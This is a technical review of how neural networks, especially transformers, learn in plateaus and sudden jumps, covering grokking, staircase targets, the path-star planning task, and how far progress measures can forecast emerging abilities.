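In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved that the order in which parts of a transformer are trained can matter. They studied a one-layer transformer that had to detect whether a word contained a particular letter, when the input didn't specify which letter. The network could learn this if the output layer was trained for one gradient step, then attention for one step, then the output layer to the end. If attention was trained for its single step first, starting from even attention weights, no later training of the output layer could make the network accurate for every possible letter. Training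 only one of the two parts also failed.

Attention depends on the output weights, yet supplying a finished MLP didn't remove the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's experiment. The full equations of Zucchet and colleagues show how both can be true. If the output weights start at their final values, attention still starts out even, and the wait is still proportional to T. Starting attention at its final value does remove the plateau, because the output weights then learn at full speed from the first step.

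### Attention in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu also looked at language models with public checkpoints from early in training. They had Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, answer 100 simple science questions, and compared the hidden states for the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. Before training, the average similarity between these states was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

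Language models therefore go through a similar early stage of repetition, but this isn't evidence of hidden progress in their attention. Gopalani and Hu didn't measure attention progress in these models, and ordinary text has no single correct attention map to measure it against.

In experiments on Pythia, Baherwani and colleagues found the first checkpoint at which a model could do a simple task, such as continuing a repeated sequence or picking the right name to end a sentence. They then ran the previous checkpoint on the same text, but replaced the attention maps of selected heads with those from the later checkpoint. Replacing the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Replacing fewer helped less, so the ability depended on several heads at once.

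Unlike the BERT model at step 4,000, these earlier models could use the new attention immediately, which suggests that the other parts they needed were already in place. But the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, whereas the BERT model was still about 11,000 steps from its jump, so the difference may only reflect how close each network was. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the team chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer. The experiment identifies attention as the last part these models needed, but it doesn't show whether the attention patterns had been growing steadily beforehand.

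### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

The overall loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Tom Lieberum conjectured that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. If a model acquires a thousand abilities at different times, and each accounts for a thousandth of the total improvement, no single jump would be visible in the overall loss. We could then learn very little from a smooth loss curve about how any particular ability formed.

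They called this speculation, and their evidence came mostly from toy tasks. Fifteen-digit addition, like the five-digit version described earlier, produced a separate drop in loss for each digit of the answer. In another task, the network had to find the one number in a list that was 10 or higher. The loss for each of the ten possible answers dropped separately but at about the same time, so the total loss looked less bumpy. They also cited induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences and that appear abruptly in language models.

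In a later review of the post, Nanda warned against relying on grokking to explain how language models learn. Grokking requires a narrow range of settings and a great deal of training on the same examples. Nanda called it "fragile and transitionary" and considered it only a hint that individual circuits form in sudden jumps, which still needed much more evidence from real models. Nanda thought something like "true reasoning" was plausibly a mixture of many circuits that form at different times.

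This warning applies less to jumps on fresh data, which don't depend on a close balance between memorising and generalising. These jumps are also the better comparison for language models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times.

### Splitting the loss

Researchers have to split up a language model's average loss to look for small jumps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes an early example in BERT. After researchers suppressed a type of attention linked to grammar, the model improved in a series of separate jumps, starting with predictions that used long stretches of context and moving on to those that used shorter ones. The overall validation loss fell smoothly throughout.

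Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and also by direction of movement through the weights. Their reason was that one prediction may depend on several skills learned at different times. They repeatedly selected directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly, then estimated how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each token. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction b on example x at one step is

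$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

This is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it. The team added up the contributions over training and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

They tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but didn't pick out the tokens that required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, but when they split the loss by direction, one group reached 97%. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups based on grammar, such as nouns that rename the noun before them. Some of these groups changed suddenly while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

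The choice of directions seems to matter less for finding carries than for finding late jumps. With randomly chosen directions, the best group was still 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a "hidden breakthrough", compared with 36% for the directions the team selected. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if it comes after the overall loss has flattened. Every curve has such a moment, so the 36% figure measures the timing of the changes and doesn't measure their sharpness. A drop along one direction also doesn't mean the model's prediction improved, because movement in other directions can cancel it.

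The largest study splits the loss by token only. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

$$\ell(t)\approx \ell_{\text{after}}+\Delta\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\big]$$

σ is the standard S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1, τ is now the time at the middle of the drop, and Δ and λ are the drop's size and sharpness. The loss takes about 4.4/λ units of time to go from 10% to 90% of the way down.

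Most of the more than 110 runs compare separately trained models that differ in size or amount of data. The evidence about how a single model changes during training comes mainly from one with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. On most tokens, its loss stayed fairly level, dropped over a limited period, and levelled off again. The number of tokens whose loss was dropping fell over time, roughly following a power law.

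Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, keeping only its timing, and added the drops together. The result closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell. In four versions of a much smaller model, the same procedure accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in that rate. The smooth curve therefore depends mostly on when the model learns each token, which fits Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture.

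This is the strongest evidence for the conjecture so far, but it concerns predictions and not circuits. The match suggests that the drops are short compared with all of training, though each could still last many thousands of steps. Individual token losses are noisy, and the team uses the S-shaped curve as a convenient description, not as a claim that learning follows it exactly. A single fitted drop could also combine several smaller ones, or reflect a mechanism that had been growing long before it affected the loss.

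The order in which the model learned tokens fits the work on attention. Drops came later, on average, for tokens that required more context to predict, and in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, longer sequences lengthen the plateau. But drops also came later for rare tokens than for common ones, and later for code than for general text, so attention probably explains only part of this order.

The two sets of results on language models differ on how predictable the jumps are. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on a given token dropped at similar times in three independent runs, while Baherwani and colleagues found unpredictable timing in Pythia. The Pythia models were smaller, with at most 410 million parameters, and were tested on tasks that depended on a few attention patterns. In contrast, a model can predict many ordinary tokens from common words nearby. The timing may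 be most random for abilities that require several attention heads to develop together.

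## When the parts of an algorithm pay separately and when they do not

In some tasks, each part of a solution that a network learns improves its performance, while in others only the complete solution does. The most precise results on this difference concern target functions made of products of inputs, where adding a few simple terms can remove almost all of the training plateau.

### One product in three targets

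Take three inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and a model with three weights that all start at 0.01. In every row of this table, the model has to learn the product $x_1x_2x_3$ through the product of its weights. The rows differ only in what else the target contains:

| Target | Model's output | Time until $u_1u_2u_3$ reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $u_1u_2u_3\,x_1x_2x_3$ | About 100 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | $u_1x_1+u_1u_2\,x_1x_2+u_1u_2u_3\,x_1x_2x_3$ | Just over 3 |
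| $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ | $u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3+u_1u_2u_3\,x_1x_2x_3$ | About 1.6 |

On random inputs, the terms of each target are uncorrelated with one another, so half the average squared error is simply the sum of a separate loss for each term. If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the weights pay only as a product and follow the three-weight growth law described earlier. If the target also contains each input separately, every weight earns a further ½(1 − u)² on its own, and the growth law becomes

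$$\frac{du}{dt}=(1-u)+u^2\left(1-u^3\right)$$

When u is 0.01, the separate term contributes a push of 0.99 and the product contributes 0.0001. The separate terms alone would bring the product to 0.9 in 3.4 time units. The product's push becomes substantial once the weights are large, which shortens the time to 1.6 units.

The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ is an intermediate case, because only increasing $u_1$ reduces the loss from the start. As $u_1$ grows, the term $x_1x_2$ pushes $u_2$ up in proportion to $u_1$, and the term $x_1x_2x_3$ then pushes $u_3$ up in proportion to $u_1u_2$, so every weight could grow even from exactly zero. Weight decay at a rate of 0.02, enough to shrink the weights to zero in the product-only case, would make little difference in the other two.

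### Staircases and leaps

The relevant inputs are built into these small models. A real network has to find them among many irrelevant ones. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies this search. Any function of +1s and −1s is a weighted sum of products of its inputs. A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order the products in its sum so that each introduces at most one new input.

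The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has this property. So does $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, because its last product introduces no new inputs. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone doesn't have it, and neither does $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, whose second term introduces two inputs at once.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this yes-or-no property into a number called the leap. For a given order of the products, find the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest value that this number can take over all possible orders:

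$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orders}}\;\max_i\;\left|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\right|$$

where $S_i$ is the set of inputs in the i-th product. A staircase has a leap of 1, and a sparse parity on k positions is a single leap of size k.

They conjecture that a network that sees one fresh example per step, with d inputs in total, needs on the order of $d^{\,L-1}$ steps to learn a target with leap L, or d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, of which six matter, this gives the following figures if we ignore constants and logarithms:

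| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 1 | 100 |

The exponent has the same source as in sparse parity. The more unknown inputs a product contains, the weaker the gradient towards each of them, and the more examples the network needs to detect that gradient. Once the network has learned $x_1$, however, the product $x_1x_2$ contains only one unknown input, so the gradient towards $x_2$ is as strong as it would be for a single-input term. The extra terms allow the network to find the final product's inputs a few at a time, although the product itself is no simpler.

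Only parts of this account have proofs. The 2022 result covers two-layer networks so wide that each neuron contributes a tiny share of the output. Such a network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has the staircase property. It can learn all targets with the property this way, except rare ones whose coefficients happen to cancel. For certain nested products with larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved that the number of steps scales as conjectured. Their proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, the two layers are trained one after the other, and the weights are kept within fixed limits. For inputs of +1 and −1, they proved that any method that relies on noisy correlations with the label needs at least about $d^{L}$ queries.

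A leap slows learning but does not prevent it. With 1,000 inputs, a leap of 2 takes about 1,000 steps to learn, while a leap of 6 takes about 10¹⁵.

### From saddle to saddle

When a target contains several leaps, the loss falls in stages. The network first learns the easiest terms, and the loss drops. The network then stays near a saddle, as deep linear networks do between modes, while the weights on the next group of inputs slowly grow. Once these weights are large enough to matter, the loss drops again and the network moves to the next saddle. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

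In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues used d = 100 inputs and a target made of four products, containing the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network learned the single input in roughly $d$ steps. The next two products, which each add four new inputs (a leap of 4), took about $d^3$ steps, and the last, a leap of 5, took about $d^4$. In a five-layer network trained on a different target, the plateaus became more distinct as the number of irrelevant inputs grew. A staircase with a leap of 1 had no such plateaus, and the network found its inputs in under 5,000 steps.

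The same thing happens in transformers when several attention patterns contribute to a prediction. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous twelve. They divided the twelve positions into three groups of four, and gave more recent groups more influence on the next token. Their transformer had one layer and three attention heads, so the ideal solution assigned one head to each group.

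By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each attended to a different group. The team also trained transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full model's predictions most closely matched those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, then the 12-token model. So each new attention pattern improved the predictions as soon as it formed.

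In this task, the three groups add their contributions to the logits, so learning any one of them lowers the loss whether or not the network has learned the others. The order in which the network learns them reflects how much each one lowers the loss. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally influential, the network learned one of them first and then the other two together. The heads still had to differ from each other. When every head's attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only one pattern.

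The order can also arise because one part depends on another, as in a staircase. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's letter-detection task, attention is useful only after the output layer has partly learned. When the two were trained jointly, the output weights singled out the right letter before attention began to favour it, although the training procedure did not impose this order. A network with one fixed head for each letter of the alphabet wouldn't need to learn attention, since the output layer could select the right head.

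### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task in which ordinary training removes the intermediate steps. The network receives a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading from a central node, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

Suppose the centre is 3, the arms are 3→8→5→2 and 3→1→6→9, and the goal is 2. The prompt lists the six connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal. The right answer is 3, 8, 5, 2. The only choice is whether to go to 8 or 1 first, and it is easy to make by working backwards, because only 5 leads to 2, only 8 leads to 5, and only 3 leads to 8. Every graph has new numbers, so memorising paths doesn't help.

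Language models normally train with teacher forcing, in which the network sees all the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts the next one. To predict 5, it can see the 8 and only has to find the connection that starts with 8. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. With two arms, a network that uses the shortcut and guesses the first node has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that node and almost zero on the rest.

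They trained a small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a language model architecture that doesn't use attention, on 200,000 graphs. All of them fitted the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1 in d, where d is now the number of arms. A network would get the same accuracy by picking an arm at random. The models that needed less compute didn't grok even after as many as 500 passes through the data. To confirm that the models were using the shortcut, the team gave them a random first node. The models followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal.

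Once the network has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal. Predicting it requires a chain of backward lookups, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one wrong lookup makes the final answer arbitrary. The task has therefore become a leap, in the terms used here. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, training would have to find the one correct combination among 10,000 without any sign of getting closer.

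This argument assumes that each lookup is either right or wrong. The parity experiments showed that a network can partly learn every part at once and still receive a useful gradient, so the argument alone doesn't prove that training must fail. The lookup experiments are stronger evidence that it does fail, at least at these sizes.

Two changes to the objective helped. When the network had to write the path from the goal back to the centre, it could find each node with a single lookup, and even small models trained from scratch solved the task. The second change was "teacherless" training, which replaces the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens so that the network has to predict the whole path from the graph. The network often couldn't fit even the training data this way, but it generalised well on some of the easier graphs. In a successful run with GPT-2 Large on graphs with five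 arms, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal. Once the network could find a node, it needed only one more lookup to find the node before it.

### Restoring the intermediate steps

Removing the shortcut isn't enough to prevent the failure. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained transformers to output only the first node, which leaves nothing for the shortcut to predict. None of the runs succeeded, even with two arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported the same test in the final version of their paper and clarified that the shortcut harms training by using up signal that the network needs. Learning the first node from its own loss alone is very hard with or without the shortcut.

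Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to make the task learnable for standard language models. All of them supply shorter versions of the same backward search. For example, the goal can be any node along the arm, not just the last. If the goal is two steps from the centre, the network can find the first node with one lookup, and each additional step adds one more. Training on arms of different lengths has a similar effect. Both methods work without blocking the shortcut. Hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer also helped, because the network then had to find later nodes by a longer route.

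All of these methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the largest graphs Frydenlund tried had only five arms or fifteen nodes per arm. Sampling the goal along the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under settings close to the original ones, which may explain why another team had reported that it failed. Frydenlund acknowledges that nobody has explained why the shorter versions are necessary.

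In one of the failures, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs before answering. They learned which nodes were first and which were last but couldn't match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the ends of an arm requires following connections, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from its scattered connections, and that the task provides little evidence about planning in general.

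Training the network to predict further ahead works more reliably on small graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes each, counting the centre. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When the network also had to predict the token after next, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples. The network made this extra prediction only during training and still wrote its answers one token at a time.

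A five-node path, running from the centre through A, B and C to the goal, shows what the extra prediction adds. When the text ends at B, the token after next is the goal, which the network can copy from the prompt. When the text ends at A, the token after next is C, which takes one lookup back from the goal. When the text ends at the centre, it is B, which takes two lookups. Predicting A, the node that ordinary training never learns, takes three. Each added target therefore requires only one more lookup than the one before it.

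Huang and colleagues analysed the mechanism in a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. They proved that the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, because the token after next is the goal. The second layer then learns to find the node that leads to the goal. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, and neither pattern forms. They saw similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

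The advantage of predicting further ahead doesn't depend entirely on the shortcut. On a tree that branches at every node, the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training then improved with more data and larger networks, although predicting further ahead still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, ordinary training scored 10% and predicting seven tokens ahead scored 87%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the gap was much smaller, 60% against 65%. Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured that the failure they found would extend to complex tasks such as writing stories, where a writer has to settle the backstory before introducing the conflict. The Countdown result suggests that ordinary training often leaves at least some usable steps.

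*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies future targets in another way. It has a network feed its hidden states back into itself for several steps before choosing a token, and trains those steps to predict the tokens that come next. On mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning task, this substantially outperformed the standard methods tested.

### Steps that come from elsewhere

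A network can also learn the missing parts because they are useful for a different task. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a network memorise the connections of one fixed star graph, instead of putting a new graph in each prompt. They then trained it on three-quarters of the graph's arms to name only the first node on the path to a given goal. On the remaining arms, it named the first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps.

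This is the same kind of all-or-nothing prediction that had failed before, and nothing in the training rewarded the intermediate lookups. The network succeeded because it stored the graph by giving the nodes of each arm similar embeddings. To find the first node, it only needs to pick the neighbour of the centre that is most similar to the goal, which takes one step however long the arm is. When the team froze the embeddings so that they couldn't become similar in this way, the network failed.

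Memorising the connections was enough to produce the arrangement. Networks trained only on the connections could later learn to name first nodes on unseen arms. The size of a leap therefore depends on what the network has already learned, including things it learned for other reasons. It isn't clear why the arrangement forms, though. On very small graphs, a plain lookup table fitted the connections within 2 steps, but the embeddings kept reorganising and took about 100 steps to reflect the shape of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest this may be the simplest known case of grokking.

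Training a network on written intermediate steps can remove its need to look ahead. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on written records of depth-first search, which follows unvisited connections until it gets stuck and then backtracks. Every move in the record is a training target, and any unvisited neighbour is an acceptable next move, so the network never has to work out in advance which branch leads to the goal.

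Training on a single type of graph, with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, provably teaches the network to search any graph with the same number of nodes. One attention head learns to move forward and another to backtrack. The forward signal grows faster, so the network backtracks only when there is nowhere new to go. In tests on 300 random graphs, the network chose correctly in most situations early in training, but took about 500 times longer to learn to handle nodes that were also connected back to the node it had come from. The proof relies on a first layer that is already complete, specially chosen starting weights and specially designed training data.

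Ma and Sojoudi also showed that deeper transformers could check before each move whether the goal is within a certain distance, and that this distance roughly doubles with every added layer. They constructed the weights by hand, so it is not yet known whether training would find them.

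## How far progress measures can be trusted

Much of the evidence for hidden progress comes from progress measures, which can mislead. Many quantities inside a network drift over thousands of steps, and some will rise during a plateau even though they have nothing to do with the jump that follows.

### Four tests

A good progress measure should change before the jump. It should also stay flat in runs that never jump, because otherwise it may show only that training is under way. Deliberately changing the measure should make the jump come earlier, later or not at all. This test separates causes from side effects. Researchers should also be able to compute the measure without knowing the final solution, or they can't use it to forecast a jump during training. A measure that fails only this last requirement can still explain a jump afterwards.

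The measures described so far do well on timing but less well on the rest:

| Measure | Moves before the jump | Stays still without a jump | Changing it changes the jump | Needs no knowledge of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (modular addition) | Yes, by thousands of epochs | Little evidence | Indirect evidence | No, both use the final frequencies |
| Largest weight movement (sparse parity) | Yes | Moves differently on random labels | Little evidence | Yes |
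| Share of attention on the right positions | Yes | Little evidence | Yes | No, it uses the right positions |
| Accuracy of a refit (modular addition) | Usually | No | Little evidence | Mostly, it needs labelled examples |

The evidence of a causal role is strongest for attention, since boosting attention to the right positions shortened the plateau. For modular addition, removing the key frequencies ruins a trained network's performance, but this doesn't show that growing them sooner would make the jump happen earlier. The closest evidence comes from *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, in which networks that started in the right subspace grokked much sooner.

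The refit gave a false alarm in the Kumar and Sankaranarayanan experiment. It became accurate but the networks themselves did not, so a network with good features won't necessarily go on to use them.

### Runs that never jump

A single comparison run can be hard to interpret. Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained a network to sort 8 × 8 grids of magnetic spins into four energy bands. As it grokked, many of its weights shrank almost to zero. In a comparison run without weight decay, the share of tiny weights stayed flat and the network didn't grok. But the comparison network also started from much smaller weights, so the run can't isolate the effect of weight decay. When the team added dropout, networks generalised sooner while the number of active neurons stayed roughly constant. Sparse weights therefore accompany generalisation in some runs but aren't necessary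 for it.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran a more thorough test, using the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text contains "A B" and later "A", the network should predict "B". In the usual mechanism, an early attention head, called a previous-token head, records at each position which token came before it, and a later head uses this to find the position after the earlier "A". Howe tracked the previous-token head as an early sign of the whole ability.

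Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Olsson and colleagues that gives separate evidence that this part matters. Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token information into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner than they otherwise would.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Another 15 networks could not acquire the ability, because ten saw no repetition and five had only one layer. A previous-token score above 0.10 served as the warning signal. The 30 ordinary networks crossed that threshold 825 to 1,125 steps before the ability appeared, and the other 15 never crossed it. A threshold on the training loss ranked the 30 networks equally well by when they would jump, but it typically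 gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was already under way.

Howe then designed a language to defeat the alarm. In this language, knowing the previous token also helped with ordinary predictions, so the early head was worth learning even where nothing repeated. The alarm went off in all ten networks that could not acquire the full ability. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of copying at the same check, did not go off in any of those ten. In networks that did acquire the ability, it went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

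This result shows that when a part is useful on its own, training can build it more easily, as in a staircase, but its presence is weaker evidence that the rest will follow.

Howe also examined 466 grokking runs, including some where the training had been altered to make the jump come much earlier or later. One measure that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it gave false alarms in new runs and turned out to have been detecting mostly the alterations to training. The total size of the weights was a good warning sign in ordinary runs but gave no useful notice when the alterations held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalised.

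### The charge of hindsight

Restricted loss is calculated from only the waves at frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the trained network. A sceptic could say that frequencies chosen for their importance at the end of training are bound to show a rise when their history is plotted.

Selecting the quantities that end up highest can make chance look like progress. Suppose 56 quantities, one for each possible frequency, all start at zero and randomly go up or down by 1 at each of 10,000 steps. The highest will typically finish at around 230. Averaged over many repeats, its history is a straight upward line that reaches about 58 after a quarter of the steps and about 115 halfway through, even though each quantity was equally likely to go up or down at every step.

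Random drift of this kind describes modular addition poorly. Nanda and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so no noise from random batches moved the weights. A proof by He and colleagues about how frequencies compete also suggests that the winning frequencies aren't arbitrary. Excluded loss gave broadly similar curves when it was computed for every frequency, without choosing the final ones in advance.

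Hindsight therefore weakens the explanation only to a limited extent, but it seriously hinders forecasting. Even if the final frequencies were known from the start, a falling restricted loss wouldn't show whether the jump was 1,000 or 10,000 epochs away. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing.

Howe's alarm is a partial answer because it requires knowing which mechanism produces the ability, but not the final weights of the network under observation. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. Its 300-step forecast window contained the jump in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different language. But a fixed delay was unreliable when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, for example, more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump. Treating the alarm as a fixed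 proportion of the way to the jump worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way there, so an alarm at step 5,000 would put the jump at around step 5,900.

### A task where standard measures gave little warning

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found a case in which two standard kinds of measure barely moved before the jump. Their networks had to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity (both odd or both even). The right answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of number pairs, so Lin and Wang could easily adapt restricted loss by keeping only the part of the network's output that matched the checkerboard.

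In all four runs examined, the adapted restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Of the measures modelled on the work of Barak and colleagues, the overall distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer appeared only around the time of the jump.

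The network may still have been developing during the plateau. Lin and Wang trained on all the examples at every step, so a lucky batch can't have triggered the jump. The network's state during the plateau must already have determined what came later, even though these measures didn't detect it. They may have been applied too late in the calculation. To compare two numbers, the network needs some representation of whether each is odd or even, but the measures tied to the rule tracked only the combination. If the signal for each number were at 10% of full strength, their product would be at 1%.

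Lin and Wang's choice of runs may have favoured networks whose progress was hardest to see. Out of 1,000 networks, 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and the examples came from the 105 of those that had both a long plateau and a steep rise.

The researchers did find an earlier change by disturbing the training. At a chosen epoch, they made copies of the network and raised or lowered the weight decay in each for 500 epochs, then restored the original setting and recorded when each copy generalised. Early in the plateau, changing the weight decay had no consistent effect on the timing. In one example run, from around epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases made generalisation come earlier and larger decreases made it come later, although test accuracy was still at the level of guessing. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy.

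The same change occurred in 30 runs of this task, 24 of sparse parity and 16 of modular addition. Weight decay evidently begins to influence timing consistently long before the network generalises. Shrinking weights can't explain this in the odd-or-even task, because their total size stayed within about 4% of its earlier value during the plateau.

The method doesn't require knowledge of the solution, but it is hard to use as an alarm. To find out how a copy responds, researchers have to train it until it generalises, and by then they have already seen the jump they wanted to predict. The main analysis used 239,260 copies.

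### Measures that need less prior knowledge

Researchers have proposed many simpler signals. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of grokking measures, cites proposals based on the geometry of the loss surface, the topology of the network's representations and the entropy of its spectrum.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, proposed one for modular arithmetic that is easy to calculate, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

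$$\text{MED}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\left\|\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\right\|$$

Here φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, p is the modulus, and the number after p − 1 is 0. Computing this measure doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, but it does require knowing which symbols stand for consecutive numbers. Gu and colleagues report that the measure changes almost identically with test loss. It is therefore useful for following generalisation without test data, but it can't be used to predict the jump because it changes at the same time.

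The measure also falls when the embeddings shrink. If weight decay halved every embedding, the measure would halve without any change in how the numbers were arranged. Gu and colleagues themselves argue that evenly arranged embeddings aren't enough for grokking, because the choice of training pairs limits test accuracy.

*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) introduces a ratio calculated from the network's outputs, with no assumptions about the architecture or loss function. On modular addition, the ratio's spread across held-out examples increased before accuracy rose. Another general measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how flat the loss surface is around the current weights. Barez and colleagues report that it changes at the same points in training as known developments inside transformers, but that researchers have matched the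 two only afterwards. Given the failure of Howe's label-free measure, a good match in hindsight is weak evidence that a general measure will work on new runs.

### Jumps created by scoring

Some jumps disappear when researchers change the way they score the network. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this explains many abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss per token to a third:

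| Model size (parameters) | Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.8 | 17% | Almost 0 |
| 10 million | 0.6 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.067 | 94% | 51% |
| 10 billion | 0.022 | 98% | 80% |

The loss shrinks by the same factor from each model size to the next, but a graph of completely correct answers would be flat for the two smallest models and then climb steeply. A pass mark of 50% would make the change look even sharper, because the three smallest models would fail and the two largest would pass.

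Scoring can't explain a rapid fall in test loss in the same way. For a single example, cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-z_{\text{right}}+\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for answer c. If no logit changes by more than δ, neither term can change by more than δ, so the loss changes by at most 2δ. For the loss on an example to fall from 4.7, the level of guessing among 113 answers, to nearly zero, at least one logit has to move by more than 2.3. Accuracy has no such limit. If the right answer trails the best wrong answer by 0.01 on every example, and a tiny change puts it 0.01 ahead, accuracy can go from 0 to 100% while the loss changes by no more than 0.02.

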